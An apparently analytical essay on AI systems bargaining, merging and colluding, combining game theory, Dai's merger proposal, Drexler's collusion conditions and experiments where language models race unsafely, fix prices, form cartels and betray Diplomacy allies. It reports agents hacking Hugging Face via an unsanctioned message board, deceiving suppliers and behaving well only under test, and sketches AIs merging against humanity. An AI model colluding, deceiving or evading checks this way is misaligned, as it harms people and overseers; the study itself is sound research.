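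Friedman also argues that exposed computers might invite a first strike. Powell's work gives a way to check this. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and being attacked first lowers it by f. No peaceful division satisfies both sides if

2f(1 − d) > d

If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, peace fails once f exceeds 12.5 points. Vulnerable data centres alone don't make f large, because a side that loses its own can still destroy its rival's, as long as the forces it needs for that survive. The danger is that AI or surprise could let the first attacker disable those forces too. The agreement would therefore have to protect each side's ability to strike back as carefully as it tracked the chips.

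## How AI systems could bargain, merge or collude

Governments that agreed to slow AI down would need inspectors and a threat of force, because none could be sure what the others intended. Two AI systems with their own goals might make and keep a deal more easily.

Some AI systems could be copies of each other, since a company can run thousands or millions of copies of one model. If the model's goal is for the world to be a certain way, every copy has the same goal, and they have little to bargain over. This doesn't follow if each copy's goal is about itself, such as getting a high score on its own task. During the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for other agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites this as cooperation that looked irrational for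 the individual agent.

AI systems with different goals would need another reason to trust each other. They might read each other's code or jointly build a new AI that serves them both.

### Programs that read each other

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Whatever the other does, each player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, so both defect and get 0.

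In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Tennenholtz's "matching" program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The table shows what a player earns with each of three programs.

| Player's program | Against the matching program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
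|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If one player submits the matching program, the other does best by submitting it too, which earns 2. Any other program earns at most 0, because the matching program defects against it. When both players submit the matching program, they cooperate and neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because nothing earns more than 0 against a program that always defects.

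Tennenholtz also proved that programs can enforce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. Two AIs that could read each other's code could therefore enforce an even split of a resource or a very lopsided one, but they would still have to agree on which split to enforce.

The matching program is fragile, since one extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that instead try to prove how the other will behave. One such program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Martin Löb's theorem in logic shows that both can then find the proof they need, even though each copy's choice depends on the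 other's. The program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. If that probability is 5%, two such programs playing each other reach an answer after about 20 steps on average.

Real AI systems would rarely be fully transparent to each other, so Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs only a clue about which of the eight they were facing. Transparency was the share of the uncertainty that the clue removed. When programs needed at least an 80% chance that their opponent was suitable before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only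 a 50% chance could cooperate at 7% or 14% transparency, depending on the kind of clue, while those that needed a 100% chance required complete transparency.

AI systems might therefore start to cooperate quite suddenly as they get better at reading each other. However, the jump in cooperation is partly a result of the experiment's setup, because all the programs in a run used the same cutoff. None of the eight programs resembles a language model, though *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) puts language models into this kind of game.

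Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, the game becomes the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. For example, an AI that recognises when another is testing it can behave well in every test and defect afterwards, so its test results are no basis for trusting it.

### Building a joint successor

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. Trading requires them to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each will hide things from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep making sure that its managers and staff serve the owners.

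Dai argues that two AIs could merge without this permanent burden. They would build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only while they were building it, which he thinks is much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. If he is right, the AIs in any society may keep merging voluntarily until only one, a singleton, is left.

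Neither AI would want to contribute its resources first. To solve this, they could design the successor to serve only the AI that had already contributed its resources, until the other did too.

Minds that can't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal and have a trusted third party check that they did. Dai notes that this process could stop before producing a singleton, because once only two blocs remained, there would be no third party to check them.

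Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a case where a weighted average fails. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither values a smaller share. A successor that maximised the average of these goals would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

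An AI merging with a rival might accept a coin toss to decide which of their two goals a shared successor pursues. But under standard decision theory, an AI never prefers a coin toss to the better of the two options, so the pair would have to build a successor that breaks the standard rules. They could instead toss the coin before building anything, if they could stop the loser from backing out.

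### A merger in numbers

Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute resources worth 100, and each values resources in proportion to their amount. If they fight, 10 is destroyed, and A has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 90 while B has a 40% chance. On average, A gets 54 from fighting and B gets 36. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 54 and 64 to a fight, and a successor they build together could devote that much to A's goal and the rest to B's.

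Now suppose that building and checking the successor takes three months, and that A expects its chance of winning to rise to 80% in that time. A would then refuse anything below 72, leaving B at most 28. B can get 36 by fighting now, so it attacks. States face the same commitment problem when power is shifting. If A thinks B won't attack, A has good reason to stall the negotiations.

A completed merger solves the problem, because there is no longer a separate A that could demand more. But A and B have to finish merging before A's chance of winning has risen by more than about 11 percentage points. Suppose each AI's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability, and A doubles its capability every month while B doubles its own every two months. They have about six weeks to merge. If both grow ten times as fast, they have about four days. AIs could negotiate much faster than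 diplomats, but they would still have to build and test the successor.

### Whether one AI can check another

All of this depends on an AI being able to verify what it is dealing with. *LessWrong* users debate how hard this is in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* An AI can easily send another AI its code, but it is hard to show that it is running that code and nothing else. A deceptive AI could simulate an honest one and pass on the honest one's answers.

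One participant suggests making the other AI solve puzzles that use up all its spare computing power, so that it can't do secret work. This requires knowing exactly how much computing power it has. Another participant adds that the AI might know a faster way to solve the puzzles, which would leave it computing power for secret work.

Even genuine code might not reveal much, because nobody can yet reliably read a large neural network's goals from its weights. Duclaux and colleagues expect tools for interpreting networks to help close the gap between their toy programs and real models.

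Copies have an advantage here, because they can compare files without understanding them, just as Tennenholtz's program does. AIs built from the same model might therefore trust each other long before AIs from rival companies could. Each would still need evidence that the other was running that file and hadn't been given instructions that changed its aim.

Supporters of merging reply that two AIs don't need to inspect each other if they build their successor in a neutral place where both can watch. A sceptic in the same discussion answers that either AI could still cheat by secretly building another AI or failing to shut itself down afterwards. The two AIs would also need to know how to build an AI with exactly the goals they had agreed on, which is the alignment problem that human developers haven't solved.

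Dai's claim that checking a new AI is easy is therefore most convincing for AIs with explicitly written goals, and much less so for trained networks like today's. An AI that couldn't align its successor would put all its goals at risk by merging. A much more capable AI might solve the alignment problem, so this obstacle to merging could disappear partway through a takeoff.

### How a bargain could fail

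Even AIs that could enforce any deal might not reach one. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why intelligent, rational AIs would end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative.

They might disagree about who would win. In the example above, suppose A thinks its chance is 70% and B thinks its own is 50%. A expects 63 from fighting and B expects 45. These add up to 108, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such disagreements are especially likely between AIs and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. AIs would have the same trouble judging each other unless they were better than people at measuring and interpreting AI systems. An AI could correct its rival's estimate by showing what it can do, but this might also show the rival how to defend itself.

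They might also agree about the odds but disagree about what is fair. A could argue that the split should match the chances of winning, which gives A 60. B could argue that both should gain equally from avoiding the fight, which gives B 41. These demands add up to 101, which is 1 more than there is to divide. If neither gives way, they fight and lose 10.

An AI could try to win such a dispute by committing itself first. If A makes itself unable to accept less than 63, B does best to take the remaining 37, since fighting would get it only 36. But B can do the same, and if it has already committed to accepting no less than 45, they will fight. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo warns that AIs which judge actions by their consequences may want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously prevent this, because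 an AI that stops to think may find that its rival has already committed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, proposes "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategy each began with. For example, A and B could agree that if talks fail, they will draw lots with a 60% chance for A instead of fighting. They can do this without agreeing on what is fair. A's expected result would be 60 instead of the 54 it would get from fighting, and B's would be 40 instead of 36. The group warns that AIs or the people supervising them might reject such arrangements, or might already have made commitments that rule them out.

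Some AIs might not mind fighting. If a war between an AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples destroyed a tenth of the universe, the winner would still have more than the 60% it needed. Neither side would care about the destruction, so they would have no common interest in avoiding the war.

A merger would also be very hard to reverse. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers early deals to share power and resources, mainly between states, companies and individuals. It finds that power-sharing deals would need much stronger enforcement than exists today, and that rash early agreements could do great harm. AIs that could enforce their deals would still face the risk of a rash early agreement. A cautious AI might delay a merger until it understood its own goals better, but its rival might think it was stalling.

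### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Collusion is cooperation among supposed competitors at the expense of someone outside the group. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that developers can readily prevent superintelligent systems from colluding against humanity, though many people who worry about AI assume such collusion is inevitable. The table lists his conditions and adds how each might apply to the leading AIs of rival companies.

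| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Leading AIs of rival companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Few models, but many copies |
| Effect of a defector | A partial group is enough | One defector ruins the plan | Depends on the plan |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Separate training on much of the same text |
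| Communication | Free | A few limited channels | Hard to limit once they work online |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and mostly hidden | Mostly repeated |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Lacking | Probably grows with capability |

Drexler mainly argues that the conditions that disrupt collusion are also good engineering practice. A company that wants reliable answers will have several different systems propose solutions and others look for mistakes, and will give each only the information its task requires.

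Suppose a plot fails if any one of 20 AI reviewers exposes it, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The plot survives 12% of the time if the reviewers decide independently, but 90% of the time if they are copies that all react the same way. Twenty copies of one model may therefore offer little more protection than one.

Yudkowsky thinks this approach underestimates the systems. If 20 AIs much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, whatever their designers had arranged. Their goals could differ as long as they weren't exact opposites, and the AIs could predict each other's reasoning much better than people could.

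Drexler replies that this is a claim about smart entities in general, and that ruling out every possible arrangement would take something like a theorem. He also argues that a superintelligent system would correctly infer that others unlike itself were checking its work and that collusion was risky.

Drexler makes the stronger argument about what is possible, since he needs only one arrangement that prevents collusion. But his argument covers systems that answer questions inside a structure designed to keep them separate. Nobody designs the contest between leading AI projects this way, and by several of his own conditions it looks favourable to collusion. Developers could still use his methods inside each company, for example by having another company's model review their own model's work.

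The results of Duclaux and colleagues also suggest limiting what AIs can learn about each other. But this could prevent good bargains as well as bad ones, because AIs that know less about each other are more likely to misjudge who would win a fight.

### What a deal between AIs would mean for people

Several powerful AIs might hold each other in check, but such a deadlock protects only the parties strong enough to be part of it. Suppose two evenly matched AIs each control 40% of the world's resources and people control the other 20%. Neither AI can gain by attacking the other. If they jointly take the people's share and doing so uses up 4 points of it, they can split the remaining 16. Each gains 8, and the balance between them doesn't change. Rival European powers did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa and no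 African state took part.

Merging would make this danger worse. Three parties with strengths of 5, 4 and 3 can stay in deadlock because the weaker member of any pair would fear its partner, and this deadlock protects the weakest party. If the two stronger parties are AIs and the weakest is humanity, a merger could end that protection. Once the AIs can merge into a successor that serves them both, the weaker AI no longer has to fear its partner, and humanity, with a strength of 3, faces a combined strength of 9.

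Hanson has argued that people don't need powerful machines to share their values, as long as the machines obey the law. The machines would have a reason to uphold the laws that protected people's property if they used those same laws to keep the peace among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai answers that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace.

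Dai's article raises a second problem, about corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change them. Such an AI apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't accept human control, so it could lose out to AIs that are free to merge. For now, this obstacle to merging probably benefits people. An AI's promise to another AI is unreliable if its owner can retrain it the next day, and the company owns the data centres the AI would have to contribute.

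*The Polarity Problem* takes the more hopeful view that outcomes with several powerful AIs are likely to be safer for humanity. One possible reason is that people could be useful allies. An AI that was losing to a rival might offer them a good deal in return for chips, electricity or legal protection. Yudkowsky doubts that people could join a bargain between superintelligent AIs as equals, because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough to know whether to trust them. But an AI could still need resources that people control, even if they couldn't trust it.

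How long people could bargain in this way depends on how long AIs need what people control. In a takeoff lasting many years, people would keep running most of the factories, mines and power plants for much of that time, and they could use some AIs to watch others. In a software explosion lasting months, people would still control the factories at first, but they might have only weeks to notice that AIs from rival companies had begun to work together.

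## What AI models do when they compete in experiments

Researchers have had language models compete in many small games, but nobody has yet observed powerful AI systems bargaining over real resources. In these games, a prompt usually gives each model the rules and a goal, the model replies with a move, and an ordinary program works out the result.

### Racing to build AI

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models on a race game that people had played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In the game, two companies develop AI, and each round both choose a Safe or Unsafe move before seeing the other's choice. A Safe move takes a company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move takes it forward 1.5. Each company also earns 1 point a round if both are Safe and 2 if both are Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one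 0.6.

The race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and companies tied for the lead split it.

Unsafe moves add to a risk that only the winner faces. If the maximum risk is 90% and a third of the winner's moves were Unsafe, the winner has a 30% chance of losing everything, including the prize. The loser keeps what it earned in the rounds, however many Unsafe moves it made. The table shows what a company can expect from a nine-round race if both companies make the same move throughout.

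| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each company does best by matching its rival, so they could settle into either restraint or a race. But companies can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which makes restraint harder to keep. Even with a 90% maximum, playing Unsafe once in nine moves carries a risk of only 10%, and it wins the whole prize if the rival always plays Safe. That is worth 99 on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

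People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. They chose it about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to gamble, measured before the game, didn't predict their choices. Their rival's behaviour mattered more, as people were more likely to choose Unsafe after the rival had done so, and also when they had fallen behind. This fits the theory that followers gamble, but the researchers found these patterns only after their two main predictions had failed.

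The models differed enormously:

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models were more rigid than these averages suggest. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when it was high. Since it was playing a copy of itself, both companies got close to the best equal result in the first table. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time whatever the risk. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe at 10%, and on more than half of its moves at 90%.

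The researchers sorted the opening rounds of 760 individual records into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while all 60 of Opus 5's records fitted two. GPT-5.4-nano was the main exception, with about half of its records fitting no pattern. If companies or governments left such decisions to a few widely used models, a race might be much calmer or much more reckless than one between people, depending on the models.

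The study also ran races between three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies, so these results show little about whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt described the company's boss as a risk-taker, it instead chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%), most likely because companies that often chose Unsafe had taken the lead by doing so. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

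Some models may not have understood the game. When tested, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers did not give this test to the seven models in the table, so it isn't clear how many of their choices were deliberate strategy.

### Keeping prices high without talking

Sellers face a similar temptation. Each can gain by undercutting the others, but all of them earn more if nobody does. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices up without being told to cooperate. The programs used Q-learning, which uses trial and error to find the choices that bring the most reward in the long run. They punished a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised them again over several rounds.

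Such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models, which need no such training, would also collude. Two copies of GPT-4 each set prices for one of two sellers of similar products over 300 rounds. Each copy received both sellers' past prices and its own sales, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The copies couldn't communicate and weren't told that the rival was also a machine.

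Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would have charged 1.92. One version of the prompt mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With this version, prices averaged 1.69, 15% above the competitive level. Another version left this out and warned against undermining profitability. Prices were then much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price. When Fish and colleagues repeated this second version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79, 22% above the competitive level.

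Fish and colleagues also looked for the reason in the notes that the models kept from round to round. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, but more than 90% of those sentences were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound some of the games and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. When the model chose again, it set a substantially higher price. So notes about avoiding a price war can raise prices, and they probably explain part of the pattern.

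Prices stayed high when demand varied randomly, when products differed in quality, and when each seller had a different prompt. When the prompts differed, the seller whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that would stop AI agents from colluding. They used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" models were instructed to maximise long-term profit, while "short-sighted" ones prioritised immediate profit.

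| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| Two models with unequal market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

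Collusion among patient models was therefore strong with two or three sellers, weak with four and nearly absent with five. Oddly, it peaked at three, perhaps partly because the competitive price tends to fall when another seller joins, which makes any given price look higher by comparison.

Differences in ability did little to weaken collusion, though the models took longer to settle. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. This is closer to bandwagoning than to balancing, since the smaller model did better by following the leader than by competing against it.

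The two studies seem to disagree about patience. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price hardly changed, falling from 1.689 to 1.685. But a seller with a mild preference for early profit still has a reason to avoid a price war, unlike one that cares only about today. Keppo and colleagues did find that GPT-5-mini responded when its prompt explicitly told it to avoid collusion.

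How a seller connects a model to the market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and competition should push prices down almost to cost. Language models that saw the full price history and chose a new price each round could still keep prices high. Models that received only a summary every 25 or 50 rounds, and answered with a range of prices to be picked from at random, ended up with prices near the competitive level when they faced each other.

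Bichler and colleagues also paired seven ordinary learning algorithms with each other and themselves, and 25 of the 28 pairings eventually became competitive. Calvano's result therefore doesn't hold for every algorithm or market. But pairs that learned only from their own profits often needed about 600,000 rounds to become competitive. At one price change an hour, that would take 68 years, whereas the language models in the experiment by Fish and colleagues would reach high prices in less than two weeks. AI systems that can reason about each other may start cooperating long before competitive pressure takes effect.

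### Cartels between AI businesses

The company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which AI models operate vending machines at the same location. Unlike the sellers in the pricing experiments, these models can email each other, so they can make explicit deals. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five contests held by June between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting a deal as "market stabilization". Despite the cartels, it finished behind both rivals.

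In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence that the models differ is only suggestive.

The deals were also easy to break. Reece (2026) relays an episode from a July contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke 11 such truces over all the runs, Kimi K3 broke one, and Sol, which won the contest, broke two.

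Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports four contests in which none of the three models colluded, whereas models in earlier contests had formed cartels. All three still deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four contests and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with about $8,000 for each of the others.

Over seven months, Claude models went from forming a cartel to joining one, starting several, breaking 11 truces, and finally not colluding at all. These were different models with different opponents, so this isn't a clear trend. But what a developer learns about how a rival's AI behaves might be wrong six months later.

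### Alliances in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a closer match for coalitions against a leader. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so any player can break a promise it has just made. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres, which is very hard to do without allies.

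*AI Finds A Way* (2026) gathers expert players' views of Diplodocus and Cicero, two strong Diplomacy systems from 2022 that predate today's language models. Diplodocus played a version without conversation, in which players signal their intentions through their moves, much as the pricing models could signal only through prices. It succeeded with strategies that experienced players usually avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. Cicero played the full game and negotiated in ordinary language.

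Language models have sometimes united against a leader. In one of the games that the media company Every ran in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 secretly organised a coalition against it. Claude Opus 4 had been Gemini's ally, but o3 persuaded it to switch sides by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. The coalition stopped Gemini. Then o3 turned on Opus, eliminated it and won.

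Balancing stopped the leader in that game, but another model won instead, much as Rome became dominant after Rhodes and Pergamum called it in against Macedon. In coalition theory, a weaker player should refuse to join an ally that could eliminate it afterwards, but Opus joined because it believed a false promise. By Every's account, o3 was the best deceiver among the models, while Opus tended to prefer peace to victory.

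*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes two cases in which the stronger model bullied the weaker one. In the first, Kimi-K2, playing France, ordered Italy, played by the small model Devstral-Small, to pull back its armies or face invasion. Italy complied fully, and France invaded anyway. In the second, Kimi-K2 was playing Turkey and gave in to demands from Russia, played by o3. Russia eliminated Turkey by the autumn of 1905, two years later in the game.

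In both cases, giving way to a stronger power did not make the weaker player safe. A weak party that offers concessions needs some reason to think the stronger one will stop there, and neither of these players had one. But a few striking games can't show how often models unite against a leader, keep their word or betray an ally. A model's skill at the game also affects the result, since a poor player may be easy to fool without being especially trusting.

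### How much the prompt decides

In all these games, models get their goals from prompts, and small changes to the prompts can have large effects. In the race game, changing the description of a company's boss from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to how they played. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how models act on a given instruction than of what goals they would pursue without one.

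That is still useful while people are in charge. Today's models would probably behave very differently if a company told them to compete within the law than if a government told them to win by any means. But in the pricing experiments, an instruction to maximise long-run profit can be enough to produce collusion, even when nobody asks for it.

Models also coordinate outside games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to hack Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

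A model that knows it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in reality. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model could also behave well because it suspects a test. Either way, a model that loses a vending contest doesn't lose its computing power, so these games can't show how an AI would act if its survival depended on winning.

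The pricing games also differ from a race for dominance because they continue after a seller cheats. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, two sellers at the monopoly price each earn about 34 a round. A seller that undercuts the other as profitably as possible earns 41 in that round, a gain of 7. If prices then fall to the competitive level, it earns 22 in every later round, more than 11 below what it earned at the monopoly price, so it is reasonable for sellers to fear a price war.

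A player that cheats would have little to fear from retaliation if it could use its one good round to put its rival out of business. A sudden lead in AI might offer such an opportunity. The pricing experiments are therefore a better guide to a slow takeoff, in which rivals meet repeatedly, while Diplomacy is a better guide to a fast one, because a betrayed player may never get the chance to respond.
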